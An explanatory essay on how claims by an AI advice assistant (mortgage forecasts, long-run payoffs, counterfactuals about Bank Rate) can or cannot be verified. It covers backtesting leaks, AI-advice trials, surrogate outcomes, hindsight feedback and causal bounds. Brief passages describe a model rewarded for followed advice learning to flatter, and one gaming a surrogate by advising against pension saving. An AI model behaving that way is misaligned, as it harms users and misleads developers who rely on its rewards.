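Backtesting means asking a model about events that have already happened. It lets developers train a model without waiting for new outcomes, but the fact that a question can already be scored may reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question is being scored in 2025, the answer must be no. They found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and 10% in another could be deduced this way.

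Date-limited searches can also reveal what happened after the cutoff. When the researchers searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Prize, which was announced in October. A page can keep its original date after its owner updates the text. Even accurately dated pages can reveal later events through their ranking, because today's search engine ranks old pages by what has since become important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 listed the city's virology institute near the top.

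Turtel and colleagues guarded against leaks more carefully than most. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved, they kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and they had another model check the headlines for leaks. Mantic's result is less secure because its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The questions were different, but a model rewarded for correctly predicting events in the summer of 2025 may have learned something useful about that spring.

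The surest protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends this for testing, and *FutureWorld* (2026) extends it to training. Its software writes about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and assigns the reward when each event resolves. This brings back the wait for outcomes, so the model learns first from the events that resolve soonest.

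Choosing questions because they are easy to resolve can make the set too narrow. In a table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce from ForecastBench's developers, half of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, whose questions follow a few templates. About half of those from Polymarket concerned sport. Questions that a program writes from old news can instead be too specific. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a named block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Newspapers seldom report what didn't happen, so such details suggest that the answer is yes. Simple software could use these clues to get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right in the dataset it came from.

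The recorded outcome can be wrong. Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in ways that its users disputed, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for automated resolution. Suppose 3% of yes outcomes and 3% of no outcomes are mislabeled. Events with a 99% chance of happening are then recorded as yes only about 96% of the time. A model that learns perfectly from these labels will forecast 96% for such events, so its forecasts will be least reliable near certainty, where a borrower or an insurer might need them most.

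### From days to decades

Most of this evidence concerns the near future. The questions in Turtel and colleagues' test included the temperature in London on a given day and whether Southampton would win a football match. Ye and colleagues' training forecasts all fell within seven months. ForecastBench publishes its first rankings about ten days after a system submits its forecasts and its main ones after fifty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. The borrower's question about Bank Rate in twelve months is therefore at the edge of what these results cover. The claim that fixing will pay off over 25 years is far outside that range, and many other causes will also affect the result.

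In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well. Older forecasts are often useless as evidence because they were too vague or because, as Open Philanthropy points out, the information needed to check them is missing or nobody reliably collects it any more.

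Tetlock and colleagues' study is a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, they asked a few dozen people which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also asked which borders would change. By 2022, all the predictions could be checked. The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance of being right.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had a better average Brier score (0.034) than the others (0.057). They also beat a formula that used the actual number of countries that went nuclear in each period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no detectable difference. Forecasts further into the future were less accurate on both subjects, with the average error rising by about 0.002 for each extra year on nuclear weapons and by 0.005 on borders.

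The study is small, as its authors stress. Only three countries changed their nuclear status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Both groups of forecasters judged Pakistan and North Korea over overlapping periods, so the 126 combinations of country and period in the statistical test are far from independent. Much of the specialists' lead may come from being right about a handful of governments. Participants also had about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

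In 1997, specialists and other forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Over 25 years, the specialists put it at 11% and the others at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Over 100 years, the specialists put it at 40% and the others at 42%. Those estimates are so close that it hardly matters whose record one trusts, and the question doesn't resolve until 2097.

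## Advice whose results come late and mixed with other causes

The assistant also told the borrower that fixing would leave them better off over 25 years. Unlike a forecast of Bank Rate, this claim can't be checked against a published figure, even after 25 years. By then, the borrower's finances will also reflect pay rises, the price of the house, and perhaps a redundancy or a divorce. The borrower may have ignored the advice, or followed it for five years and then switched. Checking the claim also requires comparing the result of fixing with the result of not fixing, and nobody will have seen both. The Brier score compares a forecast with an outcome, so it can't be calculated for this claim until somebody estimates the result that wasn't observed.

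Part of what would have happened under the other choice is easy to estimate. Lenders publish their variable rates, so in 25 years somebody could work out what the variable mortgage would have cost each month, but not whether the borrower would have kept it or fallen behind in an expensive year. With advice about a career or a marriage, there is rarely even a partial record of what the other choice would have led to.

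### Confounding and credit

If people who fixed their mortgage rate have more savings ten years later than people who didn't, fixing may not be the reason. Cautious people may be more likely both to fix and to save, so they might have ended up with more money whichever mortgage they took. This is an example of confounding, where another factor influences both the choice and the result, so the two go together even if the choice has no effect.

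*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people talked to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, those who said they had followed its advice had gained 0.11 more on a combined well-being score than those who said they hadn't. This difference is weak evidence that the advice worked, because in a comparison group that had talked to the model about hobbies, the difference was larger, at 0.17.

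It seems unlikely that tips about hobbies helped people as much as advice about their problems. The researchers suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported both because they thought the researchers expected it. Another possibility is that following almost any suggestion helps people, largely regardless of its content.

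Even if advice helps overall, it is hard to tell which piece of it helped. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave about half of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI assistant, which made each of them just under 24 suggestions on average. An owner who can take or leave each of 24 suggestions has about 17 million combinations, far more than an experiment of this size could test, and profit figures don't show which suggestion produced them. A developer who wants to reward good suggestions and penalise bad ones has to solve this problem of assigning credit.

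### The price of a randomised trial

The reliable way to deal with confounding is a randomised trial. Researchers decide by chance who gets the advice, so both groups have roughly the same mix of cautious and careless people. Any difference in results between the groups then comes from the advice or from luck, and a large enough trial makes luck an unlikely explanation.

Researchers often measure an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's results vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. To detect an effect of size d, a trial with two equal groups needs

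*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it will detect a real effect of size d four times in five. For d = 0.1, the trial needs about 1,600 people per group.

That assumes everyone who gets the advice follows it. If only half do, the average effect across the group halves, and detecting it takes four times as many people. Some people in the other group may also do what the advice recommends without being told to, which shrinks the difference further.

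| Advised borrowers who fix | Other borrowers who fix anyway | Difference the trial can measure | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.02 | 39,240 |

Dropping the people who ignored the advice would not solve this, because the rest chose to follow it, and that choice would confound the comparison again.

At £50 a person for surveys and reminders, the trial in the second row would cost about £630,000. Over 25 years, some participants would die, move or stop replying. If 2% left each year, the researchers would have to recruit about 21,000 people to finish with 12,600. The results would then apply to mortgages that lenders had stopped selling decades earlier.

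Good measurement somewhat reduces the number of people needed. Otis and colleagues surveyed business owners three times before the experiment and up to four times afterwards. Judging by the uncertainty they report, this gave them about as much precision as a simple comparison of twice as many people.

Finding participants would not be hard for a large developer. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users for GPT-4o at the time of their study, so 12,600 people would be fewer than one user in 60,000. A company could compare two versions of an assistant this way to learn which gives better advice overall. It could not test every claim separately, because 100,000 pieces of advice would require 1.26 billion participants. A trial also gives only an average, which at best puts bounds on the advice's effect on any one person.

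### What trials of AI advice have found

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is among the largest, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with versions of the model given different instructions, and a ninth discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants came back for the second survey. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

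Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. By the second survey, the difference had shrunk to −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. People did a little better when the model had personal details about them than when it had none, but no better than the hobby group.

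Every group had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether either kind was better than none. Three weeks is also too short to judge much of the advice, since someone who applied for a new job at the model's suggestion might still have been waiting for an interview.

Otis and colleagues measured the revenue and profits of business owners in Kenya for two months. Half of the owners could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the other half received business guides, which people rarely use. The assistant's average effect was 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.16), so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

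The average combined different results for stronger and weaker businesses. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. In the working paper, Otis and colleagues trace the difference to which suggestions owners picked. Weaker businesses with the assistant were 11.8 percentage points more likely than similar businesses without it to mention discounts or advertising. Stronger ones more often made changes that suited their business, such as finding another power source during blackouts.

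This analysis was exploratory, but if it is right, "lower your prices" can't be rated as good or bad advice for all businesses. Lowering prices could help a shop with spare stock and ruin one whose margins are already thin. A checker would have to judge the advice for the particular business, and the assistant had only what the owner had typed.

Researchers can test medical advice without waiting to see what happens to patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had already agreed on the answers, so the researchers could score responses immediately. They randomly assigned participants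 to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, their answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without the models. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do.

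Much of the information was lost in conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, the study shows that testing a model's knowledge is a poor substitute for measuring what happens to the people who use its advice.

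### What people said about the advice

Developers usually can't run a trial, so they ask users whether an answer was helpful. In their second survey, Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was the same in the hobby group, and conversations about hobbies and personal problems got similar ratings overall. Without the hobby group, a developer might have seen the higher ratings from people who followed the advice and concluded that advice on personal problems improved their lives.

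Whether people follow advice is no better a measure of its quality. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them. The researchers did not vary the flattery, so it may not have been the cause. But if it was, a developer who rewarded a model whenever users took its advice would be training it to flatter. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalised AI, examines how receptive people are to advice over repeated conversations. Their receptiveness is worth knowing, particularly if the advice is bad, but it doesn't show whether the advice helps.

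The Kenyan trial offers some evidence in favour of listening to users. Owners described recent changes to their businesses without being prompted to mention the assistant. Having the assistant raised the share who credited or thanked an AI by 10.8 percentage points among stronger businesses and 1.8 points among weaker ones, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. So praise was more common in the group that seems to have gained. However, the owners were looking back after weeks of trading, and most of those with stronger businesses didn't mention the assistant at all.

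### Early measurements in place of late results

The Kenyan trial followed people for two months. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of an AI well-being app for college students. Few people want to wait much longer for an answer, so researchers often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a result that arrives much later.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that students who had practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for those who hadn't. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.047. Only 52 students took part in the comparison, 16 of them without the tool. A trial of that size has 80% power only for effects of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, and a significant result from such a trial tends to overstate the effect.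 The plan score is also only a surrogate for how well a business would do.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a more careful method. It combines several early measurements into a prediction of the late result. Researchers first take older records that contain both, and calculate the average late result for people with each combination of early measurements. They then run a new trial, collect only the early measurements, and use the older records to predict each participant's late result. The estimated effect is

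*effect = average prediction with the advice − average prediction without it*

The main assumption is that the early measurements capture everything the advice does. Once researchers know a person's early measurements, also knowing whether that person got the advice must not improve their prediction of the late result. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further conditions. First, no hidden factor can influence both who gets the advice in the trial and how they do, which randomisation ensures. Second, the relation between early and late results must be the same in the trial as in the older records.

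The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job training programme in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the long-term effect on average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. A simple trial would need about 2.4 times as many people to match that precision. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimates were indistinguishable. But the early figures were much less useful as a goal than as inputs to a prediction. When the researchers chose a policy simply to maximise revenue in the first one to six months, it did not detectably beat existing practice.

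The main assumption can fail for a mortgage because the early measurements miss the main benefit of fixing the rate, which appears only when rates go up. The variable-rate deal costs £1,112 a month and the fixed one £1,169, so after two years the borrower with the variable rate has paid £1,368 less. If older records show that people with an extra £1,000 after two years tend to be £4,000 richer after 25, the index predicts that the variable rate will leave the borrower about £5,500 better off. But if the rate rises to 6% after those two years, the variable payment becomes about £1,277, and the borrower loses the whole saving within thirteen months.

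Confounding also makes the £4,000 figure doubtful. Careful people have more money after both two years and 25, so money at two years predicts more later wealth than it causes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring this makes the estimated long-term effect too large. It also describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a product change increases use in the short term but eventually leads more people to leave.

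Companies often rely on cruder surrogates for long-run effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which examines industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. The short run can be seven days.

Training a model adds a difficulty that an ordinary trial doesn't have. The older records show how people normally come to have more money after two years, but a model rewarded for raising that amount could learn to tell borrowers to stop paying into their pensions. This would raise their bank balances but leave them poorer in old age.

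### The heart drugs that passed the early test

In a well-known case from medicine, a drug's ability to suppress extra heartbeats proved to be a poor surrogate for its ability to save lives. Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

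The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned each to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. According to Journal Watch, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

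Everyone who took these drugs in the main trial had already passed the early test. A check that counted extra heartbeats would have approved the treatment, and testing more patients would only have strengthened that result. The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected patients in some way that the count did not measure. This is worse for the reward gap than a noisy verifier. A model trained to recommend whatever reduced the extra beats would have learned to recommend these drugs, and it would have learned this faster with better heartbeat data.

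A trial's result can also be applied too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, argues that doctors were wrong to extend the trial's finding from patients with recent heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

### Training on hindsight

Many developers train assistants partly on human feedback, in which people rate an answer soon after reading it. A rater who reads "fixing will save you thousands" cannot know whether it will, and may reward the answer for sounding confident. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulated account of what happened after the user acted on the advice, and then asking for a rating. In simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, assistants trained this way gave users better results than those trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction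 stayed high.

How much a simulated result can verify depends on its source. Suppose the assistant recommends a fixed mortgage and doesn't mention the 2% early repayment charge. The answer reads well, and an immediate rating might be high. In a simulation where the borrower moves house after two years, they pay about £3,800, and the rating falls. Anybody could have found the charge in the mortgage contract on the first day, but the simulation made the rater notice it. Simulation is probably most useful in cases like this, because it penalises answers that please people by leaving something out.

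A simulation cannot verify whether rates will rise. A program could simulate 10,000 possible futures for Bank Rate and find that a fixed rate is cheaper in 6,000 of them, but that verifies only a claim about the program. If its designers had used only data from 2010 to 2020, when Bank Rate never went above 0.75%, nearly every simulation would have favoured a variable rate, and running more simulations would not have corrected the error. Bank Rate reached 5.25% in 2023. *RLHS* acknowledges a related limit, that a simple simulation may miss complicated causes that act over a long period.

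Simulated people are less reliable still. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with language models playing the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients did much better than the real ones. They were also too uniform. On the choice of action, the ten attempts were either all right or all wrong for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The simulations barely showed which conversations would go wrong. If they had, a developer could have used them even though the scores were too high. Where simulated patients using GPT-4o did 30 percentage points better at choosing an action, real people did only about 10 points better on average.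 For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated.

A developer can test a simulator in the same way before training on it, by following some real users and checking whether the simulator ranks pieces of advice in the same order as their actual results. Luettgau and colleagues followed nearly all their participants for two to three weeks, so this is practical for advice that works quickly. Passing the test would justify some trust in the simulator's predictions for the following month, but the borrower's claim covers the next 300 months.

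## Claims about the past and about what would have happened

The assistant also told the borrower that without the 2022 energy shock, Bank Rate would have stayed below 4%. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. It concerns the past, so waiting won't settle it, and no record exists of the events it describes because they never happened.

Most claims about the past are easier to check than claims about what would have happened. The parish register in Stratford-upon-Avon records William Shakespeare's baptism on 26 April 1564, and anyone can look at a photograph of the page. No known document gives his date of birth. The traditional date, 23 April, fits a baptism three days later, but so do the 22nd and the 24th. There is a true answer, which his parents knew, but the evidence for it has probably gone. No document could settle whether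 Shakespeare would have written the poem *Venus and Adonis* if plague had not closed London's theatres in 1592, and even he could only have guessed.

When a record survives, checking a claim about 1564 is much like checking one about today's Bank Rate, except that the answer won't go out of date. The checker still has to ask how the writer of the record knew. The page in Stratford is a copy made in about 1600, so the copyist may have written the wrong date.

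### How evidence fades along a chain

Every step between an event and a reader can introduce an error. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) explains what probability theory implies about such a series of steps. The paper is about evolving populations, but its theorems apply to anything that changes by chance.

If an early state affects the present only through some state in between, the present can't carry more information about the early state than the in-between state does. This result is called the data processing inequality. For example, if the first copyist of a text got a date wrong, a later copyist who sees only that copy can recover the correct date only by a lucky guess.

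The Markov chain convergence theorem applies to a system that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that never change and depend only on its present state. The system must be able to get from any state to any other. If it can also stay where it is for a step, the theorem holds. Over time, the information that the present state carries about the starting state shrinks exponentially towards zero.

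Imagine a switch that is equally likely to start on or off and has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. After n steps, the correlation between its position and its starting position is

*correlation = (1 − 2 × 0.01)^n = 0.98^n*

The best guess is that the switch started in the position it is in now.

| Steps | Correlation with the start | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 99% |
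| 10 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 50.002% |

Sober and Steel measure evidence by how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. They mention a convention that evidence is strong if this ratio is at least 8. For the switch, the ratio falls below 8 after 13 steps. Even strong evidence can leave a claim improbable. In one of their examples the ratio is 48, but if the favoured hypothesis started with a 1% probability, the observation would raise it only to 33%.

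The theorem doesn't set the length of a step, so it gives no date before which the past is unknowable. It also doesn't apply to every process. Suppose a population drifts at random until every member has a certain trait, and no mutation can bring the alternative back. Finding the trait in every member then favours, by 20 to 1, the hypothesis that they all had it at the start over the hypothesis that 5% did, however long ago the start was.

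A trait shared by two species is weaker evidence of common ancestry if natural selection favored it, because both species would probably have ended up with it from almost any starting point. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are useful in water, so their fins say little about common ancestry. Useless or harmful similarities are better evidence. Scholars who compare manuscripts reason the same way. A shared correct spelling is evidence of almost nothing, but if two manuscripts share a strange mistake, one scribe probably copied the other or both used the same source.

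Many weak sources of evidence can together be reliable if they are independent. If 101 switches start in the same position and flip independently, the majority position after 100 steps matches the starting position about 91% of the time, compared with 57% for a single switch. After 500 steps, matching that 91% would take about a billion switches. Real sources are seldom independent, however. *Inferring ancestral sequences in taxon-rich phylogenies* (2010) notes that living species share parts of their ancestry, so an early change affects many of them at once. In an example from *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree that generated them?*, an ancestor from 100 million years ago has 100 living descendants. The chance of correctly inferring the ancestor's state is at most 0.2502, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess among four equally likely states.

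### Cleland and Turner on how much survives

The philosopher Carol Cleland is optimistic about finding out what happened in the distant past. She argues that an event usually leaves many more traces than researchers need to infer it. A broken window leaves hundreds of pieces of glass, and a handful would be enough to show that it broke. Researchers can therefore propose several explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that fits one explanation much better than the others. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. Other researchers later found quartz grains with the marks of a violent shock, and a huge buried crater in Mexico.

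Derek Turner, also a philosopher, replied that many processes destroy traces, and that nobody can count on the decisive trace having survived. A review of his book *Making Prehistory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways he thinks the past is harder to study than the present. Researchers can't intervene in the past to see what would happen, and their background theories imply that evidence about the past goes missing. A theory of fossilisation, for instance, explains why soft tissue rots. Turner concludes that some claims about the past are underdetermined, meaning that all the available evidence is consistent with their being either true or false.

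Cleland and Turner can both be right, because they are discussing different kinds of claims. An asteroid impact spreads dust around the world, while an animal's colour leaves traces only in its own remains. An event can also leave many traces but none of the detail in question. A fire investigator may find overwhelming evidence that a house burned down in 1850 but no evidence of what was written in a letter inside. Finding a decisive trace can settle a question, but failing to find one settles little, because the trace may have decayed or be somewhere nobody has looked.

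### Questions that people gave up too early

Turner predicted that scientists would probably never learn the colours of the dinosaurs. According to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, researchers assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive fossilisation. Then the palaeontologist Jakob Vinther decided to look for melanosomes, the tiny packets that hold the pigment melanin, instead of the pigment itself. In living birds, long melanosomes tend to occur in black feathers and rounder ones in reddish-brown feathers. Even Vinther's supervisor was doubtful, according to The Scientist. Vinther and his colleagues reported melanosomes in fossil feathers in 2008, and by 2010 researchers had proposed colours for two feathered dinosaurs. Scientists still dispute the findings, partly because heat and pressure may have changed the melanosomes.

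Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, examines his mistaken prediction that nobody would ever know what colors dinosaurs were. He argues that Vinther's discovery supports optimism about what we can learn about the past less than it might seem to. This is reasonable, since Vinther found a trace that had survived, rather than recovering one that had been destroyed. Turner also asks what rule would have stopped him from making the prediction, and finds it hard to state one that isn't too cautious. "Never say never" would have worked, but it would also forbid the claim that nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning he died.

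Ancient DNA reopened the question of whether Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, which bones had left in dispute. In 1997, researchers recovered Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, and it showed no sign of interbreeding. In 2010, a draft of the main Neanderthal genome showed that people outside Africa had inherited roughly 1–4% of their DNA from Neanderthals. A single maternal line can easily die out, but the rest of the genome comes down through many lines, so fragments survived in billions of people. Sober and Steel describe this kind of branching.

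The Herculaneum scrolls are a different case, because everyone knew where the evidence was. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, the heat turned a library of papyrus scrolls into lumps of charcoal that tend to crumble when unrolled. Researchers later scanned some of them with powerful X-rays, and contestants in a public competition trained software to recognise ink in the scans. By February 2024, the winners had read more than 2,000 Greek characters from an unopened scroll.

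People can therefore say "nobody will ever know" for different reasons. For the scrolls, the reason was only that no method existed yet. For dinosaur colours, it was a belief about decay that few people had tested. The claim is more reliable when the belief about decay is well tested. The oldest DNA sequenced by 2022 was about two million years old, and dinosaurs other than birds died out 66 million years ago, so it is fairly safe to say that nobody will read a *Tyrannosaurus* genome. A careful checker would mark such claims "no known evidence" and add the date and the reason, so that somebody can look again if the reason no longer holds. This makes little difference to a training run this year, since a claim that requires a particle accelerator to check can't be checked cheaply anyway.

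### Why a perfect trial leaves single cases open

A new method can find evidence of a past event that earlier researchers missed, but events that would have happened under different conditions leave no evidence. Researchers usually run a randomised trial instead, but even a perfect trial gives only an average effect and may not show what caused the result in one person.

Suppose a trial, so large that chance plays no part, finds that 30% of people who take a drug get a headache, compared with 20% of people who don't. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) work out how much such a trial leaves open about the probability that someone who took the drug and got a headache would have been fine without it.

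Each person in the trial belongs to one of four types, but nobody can tell which, because each person either takes the drug or goes without it. Here are two possible mixtures of types.

| Type of person | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Headache either way | 20% | 0% |
| Headache only with the drug | 10% | 30% |
| Headache only without the drug | 0% | 20% |
| No headache either way | 70% | 50% |
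| **Headaches among those who take the drug** | 30% | 30% |
| **Headaches among those who don't** | 20% | 20% |
| **Chance that the drug was necessary for a given user's headache** | 1/3 | 1 |

Both mixtures produce exactly the same trial results. In mixture A, the drug was necessary for one headache in three among the people who took it. In mixture B, it was necessary for every one of them, and it also prevented headaches in another fifth of the population. The general limits are

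*lower limit = (p − q) ÷ p, or 0 if that is negative*

*upper limit = (1 − q) ÷ p, or 1 if that is larger*

where p is the rate with the drug and q is the rate without it. Here they give one third and one, and a larger trial would not narrow the range. If the drug can't prevent headaches in anyone, mixture B is impossible and the answer is exactly one third. That assumption has to come from knowledge of how the drug works. A trial can't confirm it, though the data can sometimes show that it is false.

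Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a manufacturer responsible only if its product more than doubled the risk. Above that threshold, the lower limit on the probability that the product caused the harm is more than one half, which meets the standard of "more probable than not". But a product that raises the risk by less may also meet the standard. The headache drug multiplies the risk by only 1.5, and it could still have caused every headache among the people who took it.

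Extra information can narrow the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses other facts about the people in the study. Suppose half the population carries a certain gene. Among carriers, 60% get headaches with the drug and 20% without it. Among non-carriers, none get headaches with the drug and 20% get them without it. The overall rates are still 30% with the drug and 20% without it, but everyone who took the drug and got a headache must be a carrier, so the lower limit rises from one third to two thirds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the limits using partial knowledge of what causes what.

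Combining a trial with records of what people do by choice can sometimes remove all uncertainty. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who died after taking a painkiller. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 who didn't, so the manufacturer says the drug does little harm. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it, which makes the drug look even safer.

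Together, the figures prove the opposite. The trial shows that 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Outside the trial, half of patients avoid the drug and 28 in 1,000 of them die, which already accounts for 14 deaths in every 1,000 patients overall. So none of the people who choose the drug would have died without it. Yet 2 in 1,000 of them do die, so the drug must have caused all of those deaths. From the trial figures alone, the usual calculation would have put the chance that the drug caused a user's death at one in eight.

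Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers, and small changes in them greatly affect the result. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 14.5 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower limit would have dropped from 100% to 50%. Few real studies are precise enough to rule out an error of that size.

### Bank Rate without the energy shock

A perfect trial of the assistant's claim would run thousands of copies of Britain from 2022, with the energy shock in a randomly chosen half. Suppose Bank Rate reached 4% in 90% of the copies with the shock and 30% of those without it. In the real Britain, the shock happened and Bank Rate went above 4%. By the same formulas, the chance that it would have stayed below 4% without the shock is between 67% and 78%. Even this trial, which is impossible to run, would give the borrower only a range of probabilities and not a yes or no.

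Nobody can observe Britain without the rise in gas prices, so economists use a model instead. An economist fits the model to past data, removes the rise in gas prices and calculates a new path for Bank Rate. The claim depends on how much inflation the shock added and how strongly the Bank of England reacted to it, and nobody observed either number. Bank Rate peaked at 5.25%, so the claim is true only if it would have peaked more than 1.25 points lower, below 4%, without the shock. That requires the shock to have added more than 2.5 points of inflation if the Bank raised rates by half a point for each of those points, or more than 5 if it raised them by a quarter of a point.

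Two economists could accept the same data and still disagree about both numbers. Central banks often try to ignore a jump in energy prices that they expect to pass, but they react if it starts to raise wages. It is hard to tell how much of the later rise in wages the jump caused. Tian and Pearl warn that their limits assume that the system doesn't change between the observation and its use. They consider this assumption less justified for an economy, where new shocks keep arriving, than for a patient's response to a drug.

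Records can still settle some of the claims that the counterfactual depends on. British inflation was already 5.5% in January 2022, the month before the invasion, well above the Bank's 2% target, and the Bank had begun raising rates in December 2021. Both facts suggest rates would have risen somewhat anyway. Comparisons with other places give conflicting evidence. The United States had a much smaller energy shock, and its central bank still raised rates above 5%, but its government had also spent more heavily during the pandemic. The European Central Bank faced a severe energy shock and stopped raising its deposit rate at 4%. An assistant could honestly say that the shock probably made Bank Rate higher, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 4%.

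### How historians test a "what if"

In 1906, the German sociologist Max Weber tested a counterfactual by finding the general rule it depends on and checking that rule in cases that did happen. The claim was that a Persian victory at Marathon in 490 BC would have changed the course of Greek culture. Weber looked at other peoples Persia had conquered, among whom it had used local religion as a tool of government.

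In 1996, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published a list of tests for judging counterfactuals. Anyone proposing a counterfactual should say exactly what is different and alter as little of the known history as possible. The change must not require other changes that would undermine the conclusion. The generalisations that link the change to the result should fit established theory and statistics, and should ideally imply something new that other evidence can confirm or refute. These tests can identify poor counterfactuals, but passing them shows only that a counterfactual is plausible, and several incompatible ones can pass.

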